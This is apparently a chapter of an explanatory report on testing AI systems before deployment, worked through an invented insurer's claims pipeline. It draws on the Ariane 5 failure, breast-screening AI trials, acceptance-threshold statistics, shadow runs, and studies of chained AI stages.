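Safety engineers often have to decide whether a component's past service can count towards a new use. An argument that it can is called a "proven in use" argument. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers such arguments.

According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows past operation to count only if it involved an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under a rule like that, the insurer's extraction record would not count towards coverage, and a new invoice layout might disqualify it even for extraction.

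Salako and colleagues think this rule can be too strict, since small changes rarely make a reliable system much less reliable. It is easier to defend where a rare failure could kill people and nobody can say how much a change matters. It is also harder to manipulate than a discount, because it leaves no number to adjust.

Other rules are looser. French law on railway safety requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. Under the FDA's 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer must show that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that such rules don't specify how much an old record should count alongside new results, so people tend to use all of it or none.

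The looser rules still require someone to examine what has changed. The SAFE project's *Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW*, a document on using ready-made components, includes an analysis of changes in its account of proven-in-use arguments. If the insurer's head of claims did such an analysis for coverage, it would mostly repeat the comparison of the two stages and would show that the system has never been used for coverage.

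### Ariane 5

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows how a good record can leave out the conditions that matter. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Nearly the same software had worked well on Ariane 4.

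Part of this software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature. The project kept it anyway for commonality, and the Board presumed that engineers had been reluctant to change software that "worked well on Ariane 4".

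During those 40 seconds, the software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit number, which can't be higher than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always stayed below that limit. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value went over the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

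Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal velocity, that belief was correct on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

Testing didn't catch the mistake. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference system, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that this qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated the units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

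A thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights wouldn't have revealed the problem, because none of them could have produced such a high value. Discounting the record wouldn't have dealt with this properly, because a discount reduces how many cases the record counts for, and the record contained no cases of the kind that mattered.

The Board acknowledged that errors like this are hard to spot in a project with thousands of potential problems. Such errors may be even harder to find in an AI system, which usually has no single numerical limit that an engineer can look up. The insurer is also proposing a bigger change than the Ariane 5 project made, because the Ariane 5 unit had the same job as before.

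The Board's recommendations included explicit restrictions on the use of each piece of equipment and a check of the values its software assumes. The insurer could similarly list the types of document, policy and loss in its 5,000 checks, so that anyone who relies on the record can see which types, such as flood claims, it leaves out.

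## Testing the new stage on its own

The invented insurer's only direct evidence about coverage is the small trial in which the system got 12 of 150 decisions wrong. Suppose the supplier then changes the system so that it rereads the original documents before deciding, and the head of claims asks for a larger test. The insurer would take these steps in order:

1. Choose a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct for each claim.
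2. Draw claims like those that will reach the coverage stage.
3. Fix an acceptance threshold, the result the system must reach to be given the stage.
4. Measure how well handlers decide the same claims.
5. Test the system on stored claims.
6. Do a shadow run, in which the system decides live claims but nobody acts on its decisions.

Breast-cancer screening is a well-documented example because researchers have tested AI in several parts of the workflow. In most European programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram. Colleagues settle any disagreements between them, and the programme recalls women with suspicious findings for more tests.

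### Choosing the reference standard

A system's measured accuracy can vary widely with the reference standard. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored scans from the UK's National Health Service. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found at the time. When the researchers also counted cancers found over the following 39 months, the AI had flagged 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The wider standard is more useful because it includes cancers that the original readers missed.

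The choice can also determine whether an update looks like an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one product on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%).

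To set the reference standard, the insurer would do better to have two experienced handlers decide each closed claim separately, without seeing the original decision or the system's, and have a lawyer settle any differences. Using the original decisions would be easiest, but it would measure agreement with handlers rather than correctness. If the system noticed a policy amendment that the original handler had overlooked, its decision would count as an error.

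Some claims will remain disputed even then. Leaving them out makes the test too easy, since many will resemble the worn-seal claim. The insurer can instead calculate the error rate twice, first counting the system as right on every disputed claim and then as wrong on every one. With 20 disputed claims in 1,000, the two results differ by two percentage points. If the system passes only on the favourable count, the insurer doesn't yet know whether it is good enough, and handlers could keep that type of claim.

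A panel can also agree and be wrong. If everyone at the insurer has learned to read "sudden" more narrowly than a court would, the reference standard will contain the same mistake. Rulings on past appeals can reveal such mistakes, though mostly for refused claims.

### Drawing claims as they will reach the stage

When testing on stored cases, it is easy to select them using information that nobody had at the time of the decision. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running machine-learning models inside medical record systems, describes this as a common fault in test data. An insurer would make the same mistake if it sampled only claims closed within three months, and it would miss the most difficult claims, which take longer. It should sample from every claim that reached the coverage stage in a recent period, including those still open.

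Sometimes a better reference standard makes the sample less representative. Kelly and colleagues excluded women who had no later screening, because they couldn't confirm that these women had been free of cancer. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who struggle to attend screening.

People can also bias a test by choosing which cases the AI handles. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use software with AI support. Some used it for scans that the AI had already tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis to adjust for the bias. If handlers at the invented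 insurer could choose which claims to give the system, they might well keep the difficult ones for themselves.

Earlier stages filter cases too. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study in which the AI couldn't read about a tenth of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use. De Vries and colleagues point out that any benefit would be smaller when averaged over all the women screened.

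At the insurer, staff who sort claims may send suspected fraud to a specialist team. The coverage test can leave those claims out as long as staff keep diverting them. If the insurer later automates sorting, the mix of claims may change and the test result may no longer apply. The mix also matters if the system can pass uncertain claims to a handler. If the system decides only the 700 easiest claims in 1,000 and gets 1% of them wrong, that rate isn't comparable with the handlers' error rate on all 1,000. The insurer should compare the two error rates on the same 700 claims.

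The test should use forms as the system filled them in, before anyone corrected them. But only about 12 in 1,000 of those forms will be faulty, so failures that appear only when stages are combined need a separate test.

A random sample can miss rare but costly cases. If one claim in 200 involves a house fire, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. The insurer can draw extra fire claims, report their results separately, and weight those claims by their normal share in the overall error rate. Kelly and colleagues did something similar with cancers that appeared between screenings. Local records were incomplete, so they added known cases until each screening service matched its reported rate.

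### How many claims a threshold requires

The insurer should set the acceptance threshold before anyone sees the results, because a disappointing figure can easily start to seem acceptable. For example, it might require 95% confidence that the error rate on coverage is below 5%.

If the true error rate is e, the chance of getting n independent claims right in a row is

(1 − e)^n.

If the error rate is 5%, the chance of 59 correct decisions in a row is just under 5%. A run of 59 correct decisions is therefore enough to support a ceiling of 5% on the error rate. A ceiling of 1% requires 299 correct decisions in a row.

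These are the smallest possible tests, and a good system will often fail them. A system with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting 59 claims in a row right. The insurer can make the test fairer by checking more claims and allowing some errors.

| Errors allowed | Claims needed to support a 5% ceiling | Chance that a system with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
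| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |
| 9 | 311 | 90% |

The insurer has to choose a row in advance. If it starts with 59 claims, finds an error and keeps adding claims until the total looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

When a test does produce errors, an interval shows which error rates are consistent with the result. The Wilson interval, which de Vries and colleagues also used, works reasonably well with small numbers:

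(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 errors in 150, p is 0.08 and the interval runs from about 4.6% to 13.5%. The interval includes 5%, so the small trial didn't prove that the system's error rate was above 5%, but it was much further from showing that the rate was below that.

Checking a separate ceiling on wrong payments requires a larger test. If 85% of claims are valid, 1,000 claims include only about 150 that the system should refuse, and only those 150 can be used to check the ceiling. The problem is much worse in cancer screening because cancer is rare. De Vries and colleagues calculated that they needed 65 confirmed cancers for a good chance of showing that their main AI workflow was no worse than two human readers. At the cancer rate they later observed, finding 65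 would require screening about 6,700 women.

### Comparing the system with handlers

A 5% ceiling may be stricter or looser than the current error rate, so the insurer also needs to know how often handlers are wrong on the same claims. It can score their original decisions against the panel's answers. This is better than asking handlers to decide the claims again, because people may take more care when they know they are being studied. During GEMINI, routine readers found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre. De Vries and colleagues mention the readers' awareness of the study and pandemic delays to screening as possible reasons.

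A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a chosen amount, called the margin. The insurer might decide that the system's error rate can be at most two percentage points above the handlers'. The system passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies below two points.

Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 stored claims, and the panel agrees on an answer for all of them. The system gets 34 wrong and handlers get 30 wrong. They are both wrong on 12 claims, so the system alone is wrong on 22 and the handlers alone on 18. If b is 22, c is 18 and n is 1,000, the difference and its approximate interval are

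(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

This gives a difference of 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.6, so the system passes.

With 300 claims and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −1.9 to 2.7 points and the system would fail. An ordinary significance test would not detect a difference in either case. Someone who treated "no significant difference" as proof that the system was as good as handlers could get any system approved by testing it on few enough claims.

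It matters whether the margin is set in percentage points or as a percentage of the existing rate. Kelly and colleagues used a margin of five percentage points, while Eisemann and colleagues and de Vries and colleagues used 10% of the existing rate. If handlers are wrong 3% of the time, a five-point margin would allow the system an error rate of almost 8%. A margin of 10% of the existing rate would allow only 3.3%, and the insurer would need at least 17,000 claims to show that the system met that margin. A sensible margin depends on how much extra harm the insurer could justify to customers in return for faster decisions.

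### When the average passes and a group fails

In the invented test of 1,000 claims, the system's error rate is 3.4%, with a Wilson interval from 2.4% to 4.7%, so the system passes both the 5% ceiling and the comparison with handlers. The result is different for claims that involve gradual damage, such as slow leaks.

| | Claims | System wrong | Handlers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual damage | 80 | 20 (25%) | 8 (10%) |
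| All other claims | 920 | 14 (1.5%) | 22 (2.4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 34 (3.4%) | 30 (3.0%) |

The system is slightly better than handlers on most claims and much worse on gradual damage. This doesn't show in the average because gradual damage makes up only 8% of claims. Customers with slow leaks would bear most of the errors, while the insurer's test results would appear to justify the system.

The insurer could respond by leaving gradual-damage claims to handlers and narrowing the context of use to the rest. Before the test, it should choose which groups to examine, since one group in twenty may look bad by chance. If it excludes a group because of an unexpected weakness, it should confirm the narrower result on fresh claims.

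Results for small groups are often inconclusive. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI failed their non-inferiority test for sensitivity among women of mixed ethnicity and women from the most deprived tenth of areas, which meant the data couldn't rule out a shortfall of more than five points. Among the women from the most deprived areas, the AI had caught more cancers than the first reader. Only 21 women in the mixed-ethnicity group had cancer, although the study included about 116,000 women. The researchers estimate that each group would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

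The groups that matter can also be types of equipment or document. The AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of mammography machine, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on an older model by the same manufacturer. An insurer could similarly compare results for old and new policy wordings, or for typed and handwritten invoices.

### From stored claims to a shadow run

Testing on stored cases is cheap and puts no customers at risk, but past decisions limit what the insurer can learn from them. When AI flags an old mammogram that radiologists had passed as normal, nobody knows for certain whether it was right, because the woman had no further tests at the time. Eisemann and colleagues give this as a reason for testing AI on live cases. Similarly, the insurer's system might refuse an old water-damage claim that a handler paid. The insurer couldn't tell whether the refusal was right,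 because nobody inspected the pipe closely and the customer has since replaced it.

Results from other organisations don't remove the need to test locally. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen normal scan, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.890, but the 95% prediction range for a new study was 0.731 to 0.960, so they recommend local testing before use.

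A shadow run can reveal faults that tests on stored cases miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images and 0.50 on live ones, where it classified every kidney as obstructed. The stored images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs. Saving the live images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained version scored above 0.90 in a second silent trial. Clinicians never saw the model's predictions during these trials, so the fault didn't affect any infant's treatment.

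Kelly and colleagues also followed their stored-case test with a silent run, covering 9,266 cases at 12 London sites. On the stored scans, the AI recalled 6.5% of women and the first reader recalled 5.5%. In the first weeks of the silent run, the AI would have recalled 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The stored scans were about eight years old, and both the machines and the readers' habits had changed since then.

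The researchers then made the AI less sensitive, aiming for a recall rate no more than two points above the first reader's. One service just met this target, at 6.7% against the first reader's 4.7%. The other was still at 10% against 4.7%. An adjustment like this changes the system, so an insurer that makes one during a shadow run should treat the earlier results as preparation and restart the test.

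Live use can also reveal faults outside the model. During GEMINI, an old coding error ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the AI never received the scans of 4,992 women. At the insurer, a coverage system could correctly handle every claim it receives but never receive the claims from one branch.

In the insurer's shadow run, handlers would decide claims as usual without seeing the system's answers. Each week, staff would compare the handlers' decisions with the system's and send disagreements to the panel, along with a random sample of agreements, since the handler and the system could both be wrong. The share of claims the system refuses would be a useful early warning, as recall rates were for Kelly and colleagues, but a normal refusal rate doesn't show that the system is refusing the right claims.

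Such a run has no standard length. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers use different terms and methods for silent trials and that healthcare has no formal guidance on them. Kelly and colleagues would have preferred a run longer than their eight weeks, partly because the mix of cases varied so much from week to week. The insurer would learn little about burst pipes in January from a shadow run that covers only summer.

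A shadow run can't show how people will behave once the insurer starts using the system's output. Handlers might copy its drafts without reading the file, or customers might learn which wording gets a claim approved.

### What the breast-screening trials tested

AI can fill several roles in breast screening, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of study. In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, AI tagged scans that looked normal and warned readers when they had judged a suspicious one normal. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI.

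*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

In a Spanish study, AI cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the study's design, and Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* gives results.

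| What the AI did | Study | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Supported readers | PRAIM: observational, 461,818 women | 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI, 5.7 without |
| Replaced the second reader | ScreenTrustCAD: prospective, both methods compared on the same women | 261 cancers found by one reader plus AI, 250 by two readers |
| Sorted scans by risk and supported readers | MASAI: randomised, 105,934 women | 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI, 1.76 without |
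| Cleared low-risk scans alone | Spanish study: prospective, 31,301 women | Over 15% more cancers found, about 14% more recalls, over 60% less reading |

MASAI has the strongest design, because random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain the result. Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI narrowly passed the trial's test for being no worse, which required the whole interval to stay below 1.2. Newsmax's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Detect More Breast Cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but the interval also includes an 18% increase. A large rise in interval cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't establish a fall. Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to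 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%.

MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, three years after the last women in the trial had been screened. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants. That analysis could report the cancers found at screening (6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without), but not the cancers missed.

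A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI. Jessie Gommers, the lead researcher, said the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI", according to Newsmax. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists worked without seeing the AI's results, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the study added AI to normal double reading. The study therefore couldn't show whether a radiologist would read a scan differently knowing that no second person would read it. A UK trial is now testing AI as the second reader with 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

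The evidence for letting AI clear scans alone is weaker. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the scans that AI tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But this arrangement would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists using the AI software found among those scans.

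That count may be too low. Among scans that the AI tagged as normal, or would have, radiologists working without it found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 (25 in total), while those using it found 1.3. The tag may have made readers less careful, but the groups weren't randomised, so the difference could have other causes. The Spanish study tested autonomous clearing more directly, but it is much smaller than MASAI. Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed research published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for sorting scans, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

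GEMINI shows how much position matters even when the AI and the patients stay the same. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of using one AI system on the same 10,889 women. Readers had found 106 cancers by the usual method. Four of the arrangements gave these results:

| How the AI was used | Cancers found | Recalls | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans for an extra human review | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
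| Replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% less |
| Replaced the second reader only when both saw nothing suspicious | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% less |
| Combined the extra review with the arrangement in the row above | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% less |

Only the extra review took place live. The researchers simulated the other arrangements from the recorded decisions of readers and the AI, assuming that people would read just as well under them. The simulations are a good way to choose which arrangement to try next, but they don't replace a live test.

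AI is also starting to take on a different job in screening. In ScreenTrustMRI, it selected women with normal mammograms who seemed to have a high risk of cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was over five times as common among selected women who didn't have an MRI as among those who did. This supports offering MRI to the women the AI selects, but it doesn't show whether the AI selects them better than another method would, because the AI had chosen all the women in the comparison.

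The insurer would face the same limits if it began by giving handlers draft coverage opinions, because good final decisions wouldn't show that the system could decide alone. To learn more, the insurer should record every wrong draft that a handler corrects, since those errors would have reached customers if nobody had checked.

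## Testing the stages joined together

The invented insurer has tested coverage on its own, but not extraction and coverage joined together without a handler's check between them.

### What removing a check saves

The economic model by Demirer and colleagues gives a way to calculate how much time the insurer would save by removing that check. In the model, AI can carry out a run of consecutive steps, which they call a chain, while a person checks only the output of the last step. If that output is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. The expected human time is

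t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where t is the time needed to check the last step once and each q is the AI's success rate on one step. Dividing by the success rates allows for repeated attempts. An AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so the person has to check twice.

The model always has a person at the end of a chain, so it fits a milder version of the insurer's proposal, in which a handler checks each coverage decision but no longer checks the form first. Suppose checking a form takes 3 minutes, deciding coverage by hand takes 12, and checking the system's coverage decision takes 11.5. The success rates are 0.988 for extraction and 0.92 for coverage, as in the insurer's small trial.

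| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| System extracts; handler checks the form and decides coverage | 3/0.988 + 12 | 15.0 |
| System does both; handler checks both | 3/0.988 + 11.5/0.92 | 15.5 |
| System does both; handler checks only the coverage decision | 11.5/(0.988 × 0.92) | 12.7 |

The chain saves 2.4 minutes per claim compared with the current arrangement, or about 400 hours over 10,000 claims. All of this saving comes from no longer checking the form. Handlers take slightly longer on coverage with the system, 12.5 minutes compared with 12 by hand, so the insurer would leave coverage to them if it looked at that stage alone. With the 96.6% success rate from the larger test, the chain would take 12.0 minutes.

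Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three steps, at which the AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. A person can do the middle step in 6 units of time, while using AI for that step alone would take almost 12. Yet the fastest arrangement gives all three steps to the AI and takes 15.6 units. Giving each step to whichever of the two does it faster would take 35.4. The AI completes the whole chain on only about a quarter of its attempts, so the person looks at four attempts on average.

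A company can therefore have a good financial reason to give AI a step that AI does badly, simply because the steps on either side suit it. The head of claims could present a correct figure for the time saved without having shown that the system is good at coverage.

### Whether AI use clusters in neighbouring steps

If companies save money by chaining steps, AI use should cluster in neighbouring parts of a workflow. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining O*NET, a US database of the tasks in more than 850 occupations, with Anthropic's data on which of those tasks people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't put tasks in order, so they asked GPT-5-mini for the most reasonable order in each occupation. They also examined 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had already put in order.

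Unbroken runs of AI-performed tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes, both longer than in random rearrangements of the same data. Among similar tasks or occupations, people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one immediately before or after. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference.

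These results are consistent with the model but give it limited support. An average of 1.45 means most runs contained only one task. The researchers describe their findings as associations, and neighbouring tasks may share features that make them suitable for AI. A language model ordered the O*NET tasks, and its order largely matched known orders where the researchers could compare them. For the business processes, the researchers had to infer AI use from the most similar O*NET task, which left only 4% of steps marked as AI-performed.

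The data also don't show whether anyone checked the AI's work between tasks. People who use Claude for two neighbouring tasks may read the first result carefully before starting the second. So the study can't establish how often companies remove that check, or whether the results are good when they do.

### What the formula assumes

Errors compound when stages are joined. If success rates multiply, a system that gets each stage right 95% of the time gets all the stages right only 77% of the time in a five-stage workflow and 60% of the time in a ten-stage one.

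Multiplication is exact only if failures at different stages are independent, but for the insurer this matters little. If every claim that fails at extraction also fails at coverage, the system gets both right on 92% of claims. If no claim fails at both, it gets both right on 90.8%. Multiplication gives 90.9%. Across this range, the chain takes between 12.5 and 12.7 minutes.

The assumption about checking matters more. In the model, checking the last step takes no longer when AI has also done the earlier ones. But a handler who receives a coverage decision based on an unread form may need to look at the invoice as well. If this adds more than about 2.2 minutes to the check, the chain no longer saves time. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking could take longer for longer chains, but leave this out to keep the model simple.

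The formula also assumes that a system performs each stage as well in a chain as it does alone. Only testing the stages together can show whether this is true.

### Seven stages of a neuroscience pipeline

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on single stages of a scientific analysis and then on the whole of it. The analysis uses video to study whether activating certain neurons with light changes how fruit flies walk. At each stage, agents wrote software using a few examples, such as 3 of 44 videos, and the researchers ran it on the full set. To pass, the software had to meet a standard based on the scientists' own methods in at least 95% of cases.

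The test used four set-ups: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and each model in a third tool, Terminus-2. Claude Code and Codex are the model developers' own coding tools. Each set-up attempted each stage three times. The Claude Code and Codex set-ups then each attempted the whole pipeline three times with instructions for every stage, and three times with only the data and the final goal. The table compares the single-stage attempts with the six whole-pipeline runs that had full instructions.

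| Stage | Attempted alone | Passes in the joined runs |
|---|---|---|
| Body tracking: follow each fly through the video | No passes in 12 attempts | 0 of 6 |
| Registration: put positions on a common scale | Mostly passed, but never by GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 | 1 of 6 |
| Keypoint tracking: locate 21 points on each fly | Mostly passed, but never by GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 | 1 of 6 |
| Feature computation: calculate measures of behaviour | Nearly always passed | 1 of 6, with correct body tracking supplied |
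| Walking classification: decide when a fly is walking | Nearly always passed | 3 of 6 |
| Gait segmentation: separate each leg's steps | 2 passes in 12 attempts | 0 of 6, with correct body tracking supplied |
| Statistical comparison: test whether the light had an effect | Passed with Opus 4.6, mixed results with GPT-5.4 | 0 of 6 |

The final stage also failed in all six runs that had only the goal. Across the 12 joined runs, the agents found 1 of 48 significant effects.

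The lack of any passes on the final stage is less informative than it looks, because no agent passed body tracking even on its own. Multiplying the separate stages' success rates would therefore also have predicted that the whole pipeline would fail. The two set-ups that attempted the joined task also failed gait segmentation on its own.

The results for registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification are better evidence of a problem with joining the stages. The researchers scored these three stages independently of earlier outputs, so mistakes passed down the pipeline can't explain why agents' success rates fell in the joined runs.

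Agents seem to have done each part less carefully when it belonged to a larger job. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking-classifier files from the six runs with full instructions broke the required format, although the agents had the same format instructions as before. Claude Code trained its keypoint networks for less time. The walking classifiers left out a kind of calculation that all the separately built classifiers had included. Horstmann and colleagues attribute the decline to difficulty managing long tasks and finding the relevant parts of long instructions.

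### What correct inputs revealed

A gold input is a correct input that replaces the previous stage's output. Horstmann and colleagues supplied gold inputs at two points to the software that agents had written in the joined runs. The table shows average scores on the final stage, where 1 is a pass.

| Inputs to the final stage | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier outputs | 0.467 | 0.300 |
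| Outputs based on correct body tracking | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| Correct outputs from every earlier stage | 0.933 | 0.833 |
| Final stage attempted alone | 1.000 | 0.733 |

Correct body tracking made little difference, so fixing that stage, the most obviously broken one, would not have made the pipeline work. When every earlier output was correct, the final stage passed in two of three runs for Claude Code and one of three for Codex. Codex then did about as well as it had on the final stage alone, which suggests that most of its problem came from earlier stages. Claude Code still did slightly worse than it had alone, so it may also have built the final stage less well, but the difference comes from a single failed run.

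This evidence comes from one pipeline, with three attempts per set-up, and nobody seems to have published results on it for newer models. The agents had to write large pieces of software, whereas the insurer would run an existing system on one claim after another. The size of the decline therefore can't be applied to insurance.

The insurer can still reduce the risk of a similar decline by running extraction exactly as it did in the 5,000 checks and passing the finished form to a separate request. If one long request tells the system to read the documents, fill in the form, interpret the policy and decide, the system may extract information less carefully than it did in those checks. Separating the requests keeps the 1.2% error rate relevant to extraction, though a faulty form can still cause a wrong decision.

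### A pipeline that held together

Joining stages doesn't always cause a large loss. *RadOnc-Agent* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates software for planning and following up radiotherapy. A language model interprets each request and chooses from 26 functions, such as outlining organs on a scan or predicting a radiation dose.

The system chose the right function in 98.79% of 7,800 single requests. It also completed 96.5% of 600 runs that combined several functions, which required about five calls each. If each call had failed independently at the rate for single requests, the system would have chosen every function correctly in only about 94% of runs. The comparison is rough because the researchers deliberately made some of the single requests confusing. The completion rate fell to 92.67% for workflows that covered the whole course of treatment.

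Hand-offs between stages caused most of the remaining failures. Of the 21 incomplete runs, nine failed because an earlier result didn't reach a later function, and six because the system performed steps in the wrong order or skipped a prerequisite. When the researchers removed the system's memory of earlier steps, completion fell from 96.5% to 84%. The insurer could have similar failures if the claim number or policy version got lost between extraction and coverage.

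Jiang and colleagues measured whether the workflows ran, not whether the treatment they produced was right for the patient. The equivalent figure at the insurer would be the share of claims that received a decision, which could be close to 100% even if many decisions were wrong.

A joined system can also recover from a weak stage. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software for scientific imaging, scored Claude Opus 4.6 separately on its plan for each task, the individual pieces of code and the finished program.

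| Results on the parts | Finished programs that worked |
|---|---|
| Plan and code both correct | 5 of 7 |
| Plan correct, code faulty | 8 of 22 |
| Plan and code both faulty | 3 of 22 |

Two programs failed even though both parts had passed. Other programs worked despite faulty parts, because running them produced visible errors that the agent could fix. A coverage system has fewer chances to recover, since nothing crashes when it misreads a policy. It might detect an impossible date, but a plausible wrong date would look correct.

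### How far coverage accuracy can fall

The system could get worse at the coverage stage once that stage is joined to extraction. The insurer can calculate how much worse it could get before the joined stages stop saving time over the current arrangement, which takes 15.0 minutes per claim.

| Coverage success rate in the chain | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|
| 92% | 12.7 |
| 85% | 13.7 |
| 77% | 15.1 |
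| 70% | 16.6 |

The saving disappears at a success rate of about 0.77, which is 15 percentage points below the rate in the small trial. Some stages of the neuroscience pipeline fell by more than that, so the insurer can't safely assume the saving will remain.

The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a system that misunderstands what the policy means by "sudden" will probably repeat the mistake. The limit is still 0.77 if the handler instead processes each rejected claim the old way. The chain then takes 11.5 minutes for every claim plus another 15.0 for each failure, which averages the current 15.0 minutes when coverage succeeds 77% of the time.

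Near this limit, a small improvement in the system can greatly change who does the work. Handlers should keep deciding coverage and checking forms at a success rate of 76%, but at 79% it becomes slightly cheaper to let the system decide coverage and to stop checking forms. The insurer should therefore be wary of a software update whose modest gain in accuracy would justify dropping a check, especially if testing can't distinguish 76% from 79%.

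A chain can also save time while making more mistakes. The calculation counts only the handler's minutes and assumes the handler catches every wrong decision at the end. If handlers miss some wrong decisions, those claims look like successes and make the chain seem faster.

### Errors that lose their check

The original proposal has no handler at the end, so an error on a form reaches the customer unless the system catches it. Suppose handlers currently catch two-thirds of the faulty forms while deciding coverage, and the system would catch a quarter.

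| Per 10,000 claims | Handler decides coverage | System decides coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty forms | 120 | 120 |
| Caught during the coverage decision | 80 | 30 |
| Errors that reach payment | 40 (0.4%) | 90 (0.9%) |

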